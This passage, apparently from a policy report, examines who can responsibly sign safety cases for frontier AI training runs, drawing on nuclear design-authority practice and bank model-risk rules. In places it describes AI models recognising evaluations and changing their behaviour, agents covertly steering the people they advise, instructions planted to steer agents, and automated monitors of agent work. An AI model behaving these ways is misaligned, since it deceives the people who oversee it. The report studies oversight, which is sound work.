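He has worked on tools that assemble safety cases from reusable theories, and he expects them to reduce errors and let reviewers concentrate on whether the theories are right. But validating a theory may take as much understanding as reviewing the case itself, and reviewers who receive a finished argument may miss what they would have learned by arguing over a draft. So he proposes judging such tools partly by how they affect reviewers' understanding. He would also add a document arguing that the available understanding is enough for the decision, and a Personal Understanding Statement in which each participant describes what they themselves understand.

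Bloomfield calls this work preliminary. The evidence he cites for epistemic debt comes from programming, and he doesn't measure how far safety cases have drifted. The Nimrod review suggests the problem is real, but AI was not involved when people endorsed that safety case without properly checking it.

### The argument that the signature is a formality

Bloomfield thinks that better methods could restore the link between signing and understanding. A sceptic would say that for frontier models nothing can:

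1. A signature makes someone accountable only if they could judge whether the safety case is sound.
2. Judging that requires following how the developer built the model.
3. No signatory can follow this once AI systems do much of the building.
4. So the signature is a formality.

The best support for premise 1 is that if the vice president can't tell a sound safety case from an unsound one, she will sign both, so nobody learns anything from her signature. Critics will probably object to the premise's use of "accountable", because a company could cut her pay after an accident no one could have foreseen, and in that sense she would be accountable without having been able to judge anything. But accountability also includes explaining the decision, and she can't explain a judgement she was never able to make. The premise is plausible if accountability requires both facing consequences and explaining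 the decision.

Hacker-Opus is good evidence for premise 2, since the crucial fact was about its training and the tests did not reveal it. But a doctor can prescribe a drug on the strength of its trials, and perhaps a signatory likewise needs only to be able to judge evidence about the finished model. That evidence may be less reliable, though. A pill acts the same way in a trial as at home, whereas Pistillo and colleagues report that models are increasingly able to recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour accordingly. The drug example shows that premise 2 is not true of every technology, but the premise may still be true of AI models.

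Figures on Anthropic's use of AI support premise 3. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected, its model Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company merges, and in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. Automated monitors on Anthropic's most-used internal platform flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, the weekly total must be between 50 and 100 million. Reading them all, at ten minutes each, would take more than 200,000 people working full-time.

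The objection to premise 3 is factual. A person can follow how a model came about without reading every transcript, just as an executive can run a company without reading everyone's e-mail. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, with people still supervising and approving the results, and that no part it measured was fully autonomous. People still set the broad direction and decide whether to go ahead. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that opacity can depend on who is looking. One of the vice president's engineers may therefore be able to follow a part that she can't.

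Premise 3 therefore overstates the position in 2026, but it is becoming more accurate. In February, AI had led less than 1% of the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that automating evaluation and oversight already makes it harder for AI companies to tell whether their own safety process works. The vice president cannot simply ask an AI system to fill the gaps, either. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, AI agents were covertly assigned an option to favour, and the people they advised chose that option 86% of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, but the figure gives little reason to substitute an agent's advice for one's own judgement.

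The conclusion that the signature is a formality also does not follow from the premises. These are that the signature makes her accountable only if she could judge the case, that she could judge the case only if she could follow how the developer built the model, and that she could not follow this. Together they imply that the signature does not make her accountable, but it may still have other effects. For instance, the company has to find someone willing to sign, and a nervous candidate may insist on another month of tests. The sceptic can answer that this benefit disappears once signing becomes routine, and that a routine signature may do harm by persuading everyone else that someone has checked.

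### Dykstra's reply

In *Accountable partial understanding* (October 2026), Josiah Dykstra, a researcher at RTX BBN Technologies, rejects the standard behind premise 2. He writes about software security, where nobody has ever fully understood the systems they defend. He argues that partial understanding is permanent and that the only choice is whether to make it accountable. On this view, the vice president does not have to follow the whole pipeline, but she does have to know which parts the company understands, on what evidence, and who answers for the rest.

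An obvious way to defend this would be to say that managers have always depended on colleagues they can't see inside. Dykstra accepts the comparison only up to a point, and he gives four reasons why delegating to software is different:

- A colleague who approves something is responsible for it by default. Others can question her, discipline her or sue her. An agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the company has arranged for someone to be.
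- Meetings, audits and sign-offs evolved to match the speed at which people work. Agents produce far more than these institutions can absorb.
- An outsider who wants to manipulate a colleague has to deceive her. An outsider can steer an agent by planting instructions in a document that the agent will read.
- People show where their understanding ends. They hesitate, or say that they don't know. AI systems tend to write with the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds, and their stated confidence is only weakly related to their reliability.

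Some of these differences are easier to change than others. A company could deal with the first immediately by naming someone, and better training might reduce the last, but the difference in speed will probably grow. Dykstra is mainly concerned with attackers who exploit an agent, whereas a frontier developer has to consider that the agent building its next model may itself be misaligned.

His remedy is a set of six conditions that partial understanding must meet to count as accountable. In the case of the vice president's training run, they would require roughly the following:

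- Bounded scope and explicit assumptions. The safety case states which model, sandbox and training tasks it covers, and what it takes for granted about them.
- Inspectable evidence. Someone can check the evidence for each claim independently of the agent that made the claim.
- Assigned responsibility. A named person or role accepts the evidence, keeps the assumptions up to date and owns the remaining uncertainty.
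- Visible residual unknowns. A register lists what nobody has tested or explained, and connects each entry to the claims it affects.
- Actionability. The people who receive the information can use it to do something, such as pause the run.
- Temporal maintenance. When the pipeline changes, someone finds out which evidence and approvals no longer apply.

### Whether a frontier training run could meet the conditions

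Assigning responsibility is easiest, since a developer can do it in writing before the run starts, and stating the scope is not much harder. Stating the assumptions is more difficult, because an agent that repairs training environments makes many small assumptions of its own and may record none of them. The developer could require agents to record them, but someone would then have to judge which ones matter.

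A register of unknowns would be useful even if it were short. Suppose AI agents wrote 400 graders for the run and an engineer read a random 20 of them without finding a fault. If four of the 400 are weak, there is about an 81% chance that her sample contained none of them. In a safety case, "Nobody has read 380 of the graders" is much more likely to make the vice president ask for a larger sample than "Reviewed by sampling", which describes the same facts but sounds reassuring. The register can't include problems that nobody has thought of, as Dykstra admits.

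A signatory's ability to act on a problem depends on time as well as authority. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic says that its human reviews of flagged transcripts almost always happen within a week. In a six-week run, the vice president may have all the authority she needs and still learn about a problem after the model has trained on it for days.

Dykstra's reply is most vulnerable in its demand for inspectable evidence. He warns that an agent that writes a program, writes its tests and then certifies the result is only certifying its own work. Using two models doesn't solve this if they share prompts, tools and data. But AI agents at frontier developers already help to build test environments for new models and to summarise the findings. If the evidence comes from the same AI-built systems as the model, the vice president can't judge it without understanding how AI produced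 it, and premise 2 is true after all.

A developer can avoid some of this by keeping a set of tests that people wrote and no agent may alter, or by paying an outside evaluator to build its own. Such tests will cover less than the automated ones and will go out of date as models improve, but a signatory may reasonably prefer them for the two or three claims on which the whole case depends.

Temporal maintenance is the hardest condition to meet. Dykstra suggests testing it by making a deliberate change, such as altering an agent's permissions, and timing how long the organisation takes to identify the claims it can no longer safely rely on. For a training run, the developer might replace one grader in week three and see whether anyone tells the vice president which parts of her safety case depended on the old one. An automated system could trace the links between the grader and those claims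 if someone had recorded them, but a person who understands graders would still have to judge whether the new one is worse.

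## Keeping in-house expertise when AI systems do the development work

The developer has to employ that person even if AI agents write every grader. Nuclear operators have a similar problem, because they buy much of their engineering from other companies and still have to judge it. ONR expects them to keep two kinds of expertise in-house.

### Buying the work and knowing the design

An intelligent customer is an organisation that knows enough to specify, oversee and accept work that others do for it. A design authority is the function inside the operating organisation that holds the knowledge of a design and approves changes to it.

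A power station buying a new cooling pump needs to be both an intelligent customer and a design authority. As an intelligent customer, it works out how much water the reactor needs, writes that into the contract, watches the factory tests and refuses the pump if it leaks. Twelve years later, the maintenance team proposes a cheaper seal. The design authority rejects the change because it knows the designers chose the expensive seal to survive steam from a burst pipe. If no one at the station had remembered that reason, the cheaper seal would probably have been approved, even if the station had bought the pump well.

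The usual reference for the design authority is INSAG-19, *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (2003), a short report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It deals with keeping a plant's design sound until the plant closes, which can take longer than a career. The World Nuclear Association's *Implementation of the Design Authority Within a Nuclear Operating Organization* (2017) gives a plant's expected operating life as 40 years or more, so the operator has to pass the knowledge on to people who weren't there when the plant was built.

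A presentation at a symposium of INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, raises the question of how an operator can approve someone else's reactor design when it probably could not design a reactor itself.

In ONR's view, approving a design takes different knowledge from producing one. The minimum knowledge listed in ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025) includes "a detailed understanding of why the design is as it is", the research behind the design, the assumptions in it and the tests that checked it. The operator may contract a "responsible designer", often the original manufacturer, to maintain specialised knowledge of part of the plant. The operator must still know enough to understand the designer's results and what they imply for the rest of the plant.

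The design authority should report to the board and be independent of the people who run the plant. It can reject a change to the design and recommend that the plant stop operating. Operations normally owns the safety case, so the design authority advises and restrains the duty holder without replacing her.

ONR lets an operator contract out design work but expects it to keep both functions. One reason is that if a contractor breaches a licence condition on the site, the operator is guilty too (ONR, *LC 26*, 2025). Another is that contractors can merge or go bankrupt while the reactor is still running. ONR says that decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to the Buncefield oil depot fire in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, among other events.

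Inspectors check whether an operator is an intelligent customer largely by asking it to explain its decisions, such as how it arrived at the specification, why it chose this contractor and how it decided that the result was good enough. The operator's staff don't need to be able to do the contractor's detailed analysis, but they should know its limits, be able to challenge it, and lead the presentation of the safety case to the regulator. Inspectors also look for essential work that depends on one person or supplier, and ask what would happen if that person or supplier left. For the design authority, they check that the drawings match the current plant and that the operator has recorded what key people know informally.

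Keeping expertise in-house is expensive. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear plant design needs blue sky approach* reports that an industry task force complained that making every utility the design authority for its own plant could be impractical. The task force still accepted that every operator must have a sound understanding of its plant.

### How much of the work AI does at Anthropic

In June 2026, Anthropic said its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, the company reported that by September the share was over 90% and each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Montoro (2026), who cites these figures in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, notes that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution.

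The two September figures together suggest that 90% may be too low. If engineers still write about as much code themselves as they did in 2024, they now write roughly 2% of the total. But lines of code vary widely in importance. Ten thousand lines that draw charts matter less to a safety case than the 30 lines that determine whether an attempt at a task gets a reward.

AI's share of research is harder to measure because research can't be counted in lines of code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes Anthropic's method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model development tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude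 led 26% of the work. This work was rated one step below full autonomy, where AI does most of the work from a high-level prompt and a person only supervises. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

Claude was therefore estimating its own share. It isn't clear which way this would bias the result, but a nuclear inspector would want a second estimate from someone other than the contractor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to bring independent evaluators into the company to monitor such figures.

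### AI agents as the contractor

An AI agent fits ONR's category of "embedded contractor" well. An embedded contractor works inside the operator's organisation under the operator's procedures, needs no more supervision than an ordinary employee, and can count towards the operator's own expertise. A developer might argue that its agents are embedded contractors, so their expertise in the training pipeline counts as the company's own.

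ONR's warning about relying on a single supplier counts against the argument, because thirty thousand agents running on the same model are, for this purpose, one supplier. If the model is found to be misaligned and switched off, the developer loses both the agents that built the pipeline and those that could explain it, just when it most needs an explanation. It would then depend on what its human staff know.

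So it is safer to treat the agents as an outside contractor and check how well the staff can act as customer and design authority. One example is the vice president's 400 graders, which agents will write to mark bug-fixing tasks.

People still do most of the specifying. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The vice president's engineers can decide that they want 400 graders and that deleting a test doesn't count as a fix, but the agents decide what each grader will check, which is also part of the specification. AI may also take over more of the decisions about what to do. In another Anthropic experiment, described by The Next Web, Claude matched a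 human researcher's judgement about what to try next 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

Anthropic's staff have handed most moment-to-moment oversight to an automated monitor, which checks what agents are about to do and can block it. According to 凤凰网, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions in August, which comes to over 20,000. People can set the monitor's rules and investigate the cases that reach them. But the monitor looks for dangerous actions, and it probably wouldn't flag an agent for writing a weak grader.

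The volume of code causes the most difficulty in review. If an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024, a 45-fold increase would give her 4,500 lines to review, which would take nine hours a day at 500 lines an hour. She can read a sample and let another model read the rest. That model may well be good at finding bugs. Tokenfeed, summarising Anthropic's figures, reports that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the issues that human reviewers missed. But if the model finds and fixes a bug, the engineer may know no more about the code than before, even though the code has improved.

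The engineer is in a stronger position when accepting the work, because she can test the graders without understanding them. She could write ten fake solutions that pass only because they delete the failing test, run all 400 graders on them, and reject any grader that gives any of them full marks. In *Epistemological Debt*, Ginac (2026) recommends a more general version, in which people state a property that must always hold and software generates many inputs to try to break it. He warns that passing proves little, since the untested inputs may include the one that matters. Similarly, a grader that catches all ten fakes might still reward some other way of cheating.

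The design authority has to approve later changes, and the staff are weakest at this. In week three, an agent proposes to simplify a grader by removing an odd-looking check, and someone has to know why the check is there. The engineer can ask another agent, which will search the records and offer a reason, but the records may be out of date. Ginac recounts a March 2026 incident at Amazon in which, by the company's own account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, which Amazon later corrected. A design authority that knew the system might have recognised the advice as wrong.

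With a lot of automated help, the developer's staff can therefore still be a reasonable intelligent customer for the graders. It is much less clear that they can be the design authority, because nobody learns in detail why a design is the way it is just by ordering it and testing it on delivery.

### What people learn when AI writes the code

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers, mostly junior, to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group that had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the other group, and the gap was widest on debugging questions. The assistant group had finished the learning task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

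Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who let it write everything. But participants chose how to use it, and the ones who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn in the first place. The experiment shows that people can complete a task with AI and learn less than they would have without it, which is roughly the situation of a new employee whose agents write graders. It was also small and short and used a chat assistant, so it can't show what happens to an expert who supervises agents for a year.

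The nearest evidence about experts is a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues at METR. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on software they already knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have since improved so much that the slowdown matters little now. It is more worrying that skilled people misjudged AI's effect on their own work. As Ginac acknowledges, though, the trial measured speed, not how well the developers understood the code.

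Ginac, an AI executive and doctoral student, defines epistemological debt as the share of a system's behaviour that none of the people maintaining it can currently explain. The idea is close to Bloomfield's epistemic debt, but Ginac develops it from a 1985 essay by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur, *Programming as Theory Building*. Naur argued that the most important product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads. Programmers who have this theory can explain what the program does, change it sensibly and work out why it fails. They can't put all of the theory into the documentation.

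Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. One group wrote it, and a second group took it over to extend it. The second group had the full code, thorough documentation and advice from the first group, but still proposed additions that would have wrecked the compiler's structure. The original programmers saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives that fitted the existing design, as a good design authority would in the nuclear industry.

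Naur worried that a team would stop understanding its system when the original programmers left. Ginac thinks that AI creates the same ignorance in two ways, even when no one leaves. A newcomer who lets AI write her changes never forms a theory of the system. A veteran formed one years ago, but she hasn't worked through the changes made since, so her theory describes an older version.

He illustrates the veteran's problem with an engineer who once designed a check that stops a payment system from charging customers twice. Over six months she approves a series of AI-written changes that all pass their tests. When customers start to report double charges, she looks at her check first and finds it working correctly. One of the changes had moved the step that gives each payment its identifying key, so a retried payment now arrives with a new key, and her check treats it as a new payment. She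 had reviewed every change, but she had not worked out for herself what they would do together.

Ginac argues that veterans can't teach newcomers when neither is working things out any more. He predicts that teams that rely heavily on AI will take longer to diagnose unfamiliar failures, even if they produce no more bugs than before. A developer that tracked only its bug count could therefore lose much of its ability to diagnose such failures without noticing.

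Nobody has tested this account's central prediction. Ginac presents the account as a framework with a study design, and the payment system is an invented example. Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives some support to the half about newcomers. The half about veterans is plausible, particularly to anyone who has returned to a shared document after six months of other people's edits, but it is still a hypothesis.

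### When nobody ever held the missing part

Premise 3 of the sceptic's argument was that no signatory can follow how a developer built a model once AI systems do much of the building. Anthropic's figures don't establish this, because they measure who did the work, not whether staff understand it. An engineer may understand a grader that Claude wrote and have forgotten why she wrote her own. To test the premise, a developer would have to pick parts of the pipeline at random and check whether anyone on staff could explain them, predict the effect of a change and find a planted fault, all without AI. Ginac proposes much the same assessment for ordinary software. No frontier developer appears to have published such an assessment of its own pipeline.

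When told that no one fully understands an AI model, people often reply that no one person has ever fully understood a large project such as an airliner. They assume that a vice president who asks about a part will eventually reach someone who understands it.

Nuclear operators have sometimes lost design knowledge about their own plants, a problem they began to discover in the 1980s. The IAEA's *Design Basis Reconstitution for Long Term Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* is a guide to rebuilding that knowledge. The loss often goes unnoticed until someone plans a major change. Rebuilding is slow and expensive, and the IAEA warns that any attempt to do it completely will probably fail. Operators can still look for old calculations or phone a retired engineer, but if an agent wrote the weak grader and no one studied it, there is no engineer who can explain how it was designed.

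Without in-house experts, there is also no one to object. People who speak up without being asked do much to protect a complicated project. An engineer hears in the canteen that maintenance wants to change the seal, remembers the steam, and objects. When the vice president circulates a safety case for comment and hears nothing about the graders, she will naturally assume that the people who know about graders are content. But she would also hear nothing if there were no such people, and she can't tell the two cases apart from her desk.

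This differs from the airliner, and the reply about large projects doesn't cover it. But it doesn't establish premise 3. Agents leave transcripts, which is more than many engineers of the 1970s left, and anyone at the company can read the grader's code. The reasons in a transcript may be incomplete or wrong, but an engineer who spent half a day with one grader, trying out solutions on it and predicting the scores, would probably understand it well. At that rate, ten engineers could get through all 400 in four weeks. People can therefore understand the graders, even if the network they train remains opaque.

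The developer couldn't put the same effort into the entire pipeline, because agents would rewrite parts of it faster than people could study them, so it has to choose which parts to cover. It could set up a small design authority for the parts the safety case depends on most, such as the sandbox, the monitors and the graders for the riskiest tasks. Its members would work independently of the team that wants to finish the run, and they could reject changes. For any change with far-reaching effects, Ginac would have someone work it out again from scratch without AI, because reading and approving the change wasn't enough for the engineer in the payment example.

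This would slow the developer down, and the nuclear industry's complaint about cost has some merit here. A utility can spread the expense of a design authority over 40 years, whereas a frontier developer may replace its model within months. Much of a pipeline probably carries over from one model to the next, so knowledge of it should stay useful after a model is replaced, but faults may carry over too. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's fear that rare cases of misalignment could compound as AI builds AI, "growing more frequent but less understood".

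If the developer decides it can't spare ten engineers for four weeks, premise 3 will be true of the vice president's run because someone at the company made a staffing decision that they could have made differently.

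## How banks hold senior managers accountable for models they cannot fully follow

Banks had to decide how well they needed to understand their models long before AI agents wrote graders. A large bank uses mathematical models to price bonds, choose who gets a mortgage and estimate how much it could lose tomorrow. The executives who rely on these models mostly can't check the mathematics, and sometimes nobody at the bank can, because a supplier wrote the model and keeps the code secret. US regulators asked banks to give each model to people whose job was to find its faults, without requiring executives to learn the mathematics. British regulators did the same and also made a named executive answer for the arrangements.

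### What American regulators asked for in 2011

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7, was the main American text for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. For example, a model that predicts which mortgage customers will stop paying may have a mistake in its formula. Even if the formula is correct, the bank may lose money if it built the model from data on salaried employees and then uses it to lend to people who run their own businesses.

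A bank that followed the guidance would do roughly the following with its mortgage model:

- Inventory. The bank lists the model alongside every other model it uses, is building or has recently retired. The entry gives the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, the names of the people who developed and validated it, and how long it should remain valid.
- Independent validation. People who didn't build the model, and don't gain from its approval, examine the design and then keep watching the results. If the model predicted 200 defaults among 10,000 loans and 350 customers defaulted, they have to find out why.
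- Effective challenge. Objective and informed critics look for the model's limitations and get the bank to make changes.
- Limits on use. Risk staff can restrict the model, for instance by barring it from loans to the self-employed until someone has tested it on them. If its faults are too serious, the bank should reject it.

Every model also has an owner, who is accountable for how it performs and how people use it, and the board is ultimately responsible for the whole system.

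The regulators thought that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator lacks the incentive to object if their bonus depends on the launch date, the competence if they don't know enough statistics, and the influence if no one reads their reports. The regulators suggested judging influence by looking for cases in which the bank had changed a model because of validation. This is a good test because a company can't pass it just by changing its organisation chart. At OpenAI, for example, one could count the training runs that had changed because of a dissent report.

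The Federal Reserve and OCC told banks that can't see the code of a supplier's model to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the output moves, and on comparing the output with other models' output. They also told banks to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible in case the supplier went out of business, much as ONR expects an intelligent customer to do. In effect, they accepted that a bank could responsibly use a model whose code it couldn't see, as long as it could test the model and limit the damage.

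### How the London Whale's model got approved

JPMorgan provided a test of these ideas nine months later. Its Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits, and traders in London had used some of the money to build positions in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out depending on whether companies repay their debts. The positions were so large that rivals nicknamed one of the traders the London Whale. The positions lost about $6.2 billion in 2012.

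JPMorgan limited the office's value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. If the 95% value at risk is $100 million, losses should exceed $100 million on about one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the office was over its limit. At the end of that month the bank's model reviewers approved a new model the office had developed, and the estimate fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, according to figures US Senate investigators later published. This put the office back under its limit with the same portfolio, and the traders kept adding to it.

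JPMorgan's own task force explained in January 2013 how this had happened. The employee who built the model had never built a value-at-risk model. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied and pasted data between them. The reviewers noticed that this was prone to error but approved the model anyway. They concentrated on the method and on test results that the office itself had supplied, and did little back-testing, which means comparing a model's forecasts with what actually happened.

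They also missed an arithmetic mistake. The model was supposed to measure how much a rate had moved by dividing the change by the average of the old and new rates, but a spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 4% to 5%, dividing the one-point change by the average, 4.5, gives a movement of 22%, while dividing it by the sum, 9, gives 11%. The portfolio therefore looked about half as volatile as it should have. JPMorgan dropped the new model in May and went back to the old one.

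The Federal Reserve and OCC had already described most of these problems. They had warned that spreadsheets were particularly prone to model risk, used value at risk as their main example of back-testing, and observed that users are less likely to challenge a result that helps them. JPMorgan had reviewers and a limit, but the people who knew the new model best also had the most to gain from its approval.

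An executive with no mathematics could still have asked what the traders had sold to halve the risk, and learned that they had sold nothing. That would have been a good reason to run both models side by side and see which predicted losses better, though not proof that the new model was wrong, since the old one might have exaggerated the risk. Such a comparison takes months, because losses should exceed a correct 95% estimate on only about 12 or 13 of the 250 trading days in a year, and the traders could enlarge their positions in weeks.

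### What replaced the guidance, and where AI fell out of it

On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing it, states that regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

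The 2026 version of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge and validation but drops the duties of the board and the yearly review of every model. The regulators also concede that for some models it may be more practical to use interpretability measures, or to compare the model with others, than to evaluate the theory behind it. That is probably realistic about machine learning, but it means a bank can validate a model without anyone explaining why it should work.

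The regulators left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers a neural network that scores loan applications, but for an agent that reads the applications and writes to the customers, the bank has to work out suitable controls from its own risk policies.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its bank examiners. It announced the framework in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title uses the US administration's new name for AI. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls should depend on what could go wrong and how much power an agent has, rather than on how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. ONR categorises nuclear safety cases on much the same principle.

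According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may also name accountable executives, keep a complete inventory of its AI systems and require approval at important stages of a system's life. These steps are optional. American regulators have thus written most about the models that are easier to follow, and their advice on those models is also optional.

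### Named senior managers in British banks

Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which came into force for banks in March 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of the parts of the business they are responsible for. Two regulators can enforce the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how they treat customers and markets.

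Under the regime's statutory duty of responsibility, a regulator can penalise a senior manager if it proves that the bank broke a rule, that the manager was responsible at the time for the part of the business where the breach happened, and that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. A conduct rule also requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation. Both are regulatory standards, separate from criminal and company law. A manager who took reasonable steps is not at fault under either standard, even if the outcome was bad.

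The PRA applied this approach to models in *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024 and covers banks and some investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The PRA expects these firms to identify and classify their models, govern them properly, develop and use them soundly, have them independently validated, and compensate for the models' weaknesses. Unlike the American regulators, the PRA applies its principles to every model that informs a business decision, whatever the technology and whoever built it.

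The PRA also expects each bank to make the most appropriate senior manager or managers responsible for the overall framework. *From principle to practice*, by the consultancy Deloitte, says the manager can delegate some of the work but stays accountable, and must attest every year that the bank complies. The law-firm commentary on JD Supra adds that the manager is responsible for carrying out any plan to fix shortcomings.

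If a mortgage model fails, this manager must answer for whether the bank had a competent validator and listened to her. The manager doesn't have to understand the model. A bank can have an excellent framework and still approve a bad model, which is the same weakness as with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

### What TSB's chief information officer signed

The PRA showed what it means by reasonable steps when it fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. The case involved a banking platform, not AI or a risk model, but Abarca had vouched for something other people had built, as does anyone who signs for a frontier model.

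TSB ran on the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over, TSB decided to move to a new platform, which Sabadell's technology company, SABIS, would build, test and operate. SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors. Abarca was responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish arm he had run before joining TSB.

There were warnings. TSB had moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines, and all of them had problems. In October 2017 the chief risk officer's report told the board that TSB still couldn't understand the full range of risks in what SABIS would provide. In its *Final Notice* (2023), the PRA describes what happened in the last weeks before the move:

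- On 4 April 2018 SABIS asked the four subcontractors it considered critical to confirm that they were ready.
- On 5 April SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident. Some tests were unfinished, but it felt "comfortable" about them. Three of the four subcontractors had replied, and SABIS expected no difficulty with the other.
- On 10 April the last reply arrived. On the same day the board met to decide whether to commit to the move and give up its fallback option with Lloyds.
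- On 17 April Abarca signed an attestation for the board. It covered SABIS in one paragraph, which ended: "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

The board papers included a 972-page memorandum recommending the move, but not the letter from SABIS. TSB switched over on the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived safely, but online, telephone and branch services failed. The problems affected 1.9 million customers and were not fully resolved until December.

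The PRA found that the letter and the subcontractors' replies were partly statements of good intention rather than fact, and that all but one came with caveats about unfinished work. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined the replies critically, ask for an updated letter before he signed, or make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the early problems. The PRA set the fine at £116,600, 15% of his annual income, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. TSB had already paid the PRA £18.9 million.

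One can have some sympathy for Abarca, who had played a key part in postponing the move once already. External consultants had written more than 40 reports on the programme, and the PRA accepted that he always believed TSB would not move until it was ready. Because he settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. Still, a busy executive could have done everything the PRA wanted him to do. He could have asked which tests were unfinished, whether anyone had questioned the subcontractors, and why a supplier that had struggled with cash machines was ready for the whole bank. The PRA did not penalise him for failing to understand the platform's code, which he could hardly have read.

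A signatory may rely on someone else's understanding of part of a case if she can state her grounds for trusting it, which can be called warranted deference. Abarca said he trusted the letter but gave no grounds. Suppose an AI agent tells the vice president that 400 graders are ready, a few tests are still running and it expects no problems. Other agents have checked the graders and say they are satisfied. If she signs on that basis, she is doing what Abarca did, and the PRA's questions would apply to her almost unchanged.

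These questions might be harder for the vice president to answer. TSB could at least have sent its own engineers to SABIS and its subcontractors to find out more. If nobody at the AI developer can judge the graders, she may be unable to get further assurance. That doesn't excuse her under a test of reasonable steps. The reasonable step would presumably be to refuse to sign, or to delay the run until someone has studied the graders that matter.

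### How often regulators penalise senior managers

The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *First SMCR enforcement decision for failure to take "reasonable steps"* (2023), identified the Abarca case as the first of its kind. It came seven years after the regime began. The first senior manager to be fined was Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, in 2018. He was fined for trying to identify a whistleblower, and his case did not involve understanding a complicated system.

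Regulators have opened many more cases than this suggests. The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, according to *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, an article by another law firm, Macfarlanes. An investigation is unpleasant even if it ends without a fine. There may be few penalties because managers have become more careful or because a failure to take reasonable steps is hard to prove, and the figures don't show which. Macfarlanes also points out that the PRA fined Abarca for what he did himself. This left open whether a manager might be liable for subordinates' failings, which matters more if software does the subordinates' work.

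British politicians have started to ask what counts as reasonable steps when a bank uses AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were not doing enough about the risks. It wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) describes this as guidance on how much senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee.

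The committee published the three bodies' replies in April. The Treasury agreed that adopting AI safely offered significant opportunities, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

The Abarca case is mostly about assurance, which is a different requirement from understanding. The FCA could tell senior managers to get independent test results, question the supplier and record why they were satisfied, without requiring them to know how a neural network works. That would be useful to a bank that buys an AI system but less useful to the company that builds it, because someone in the chain has to have understood the tests.

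### What a frontier developer can borrow

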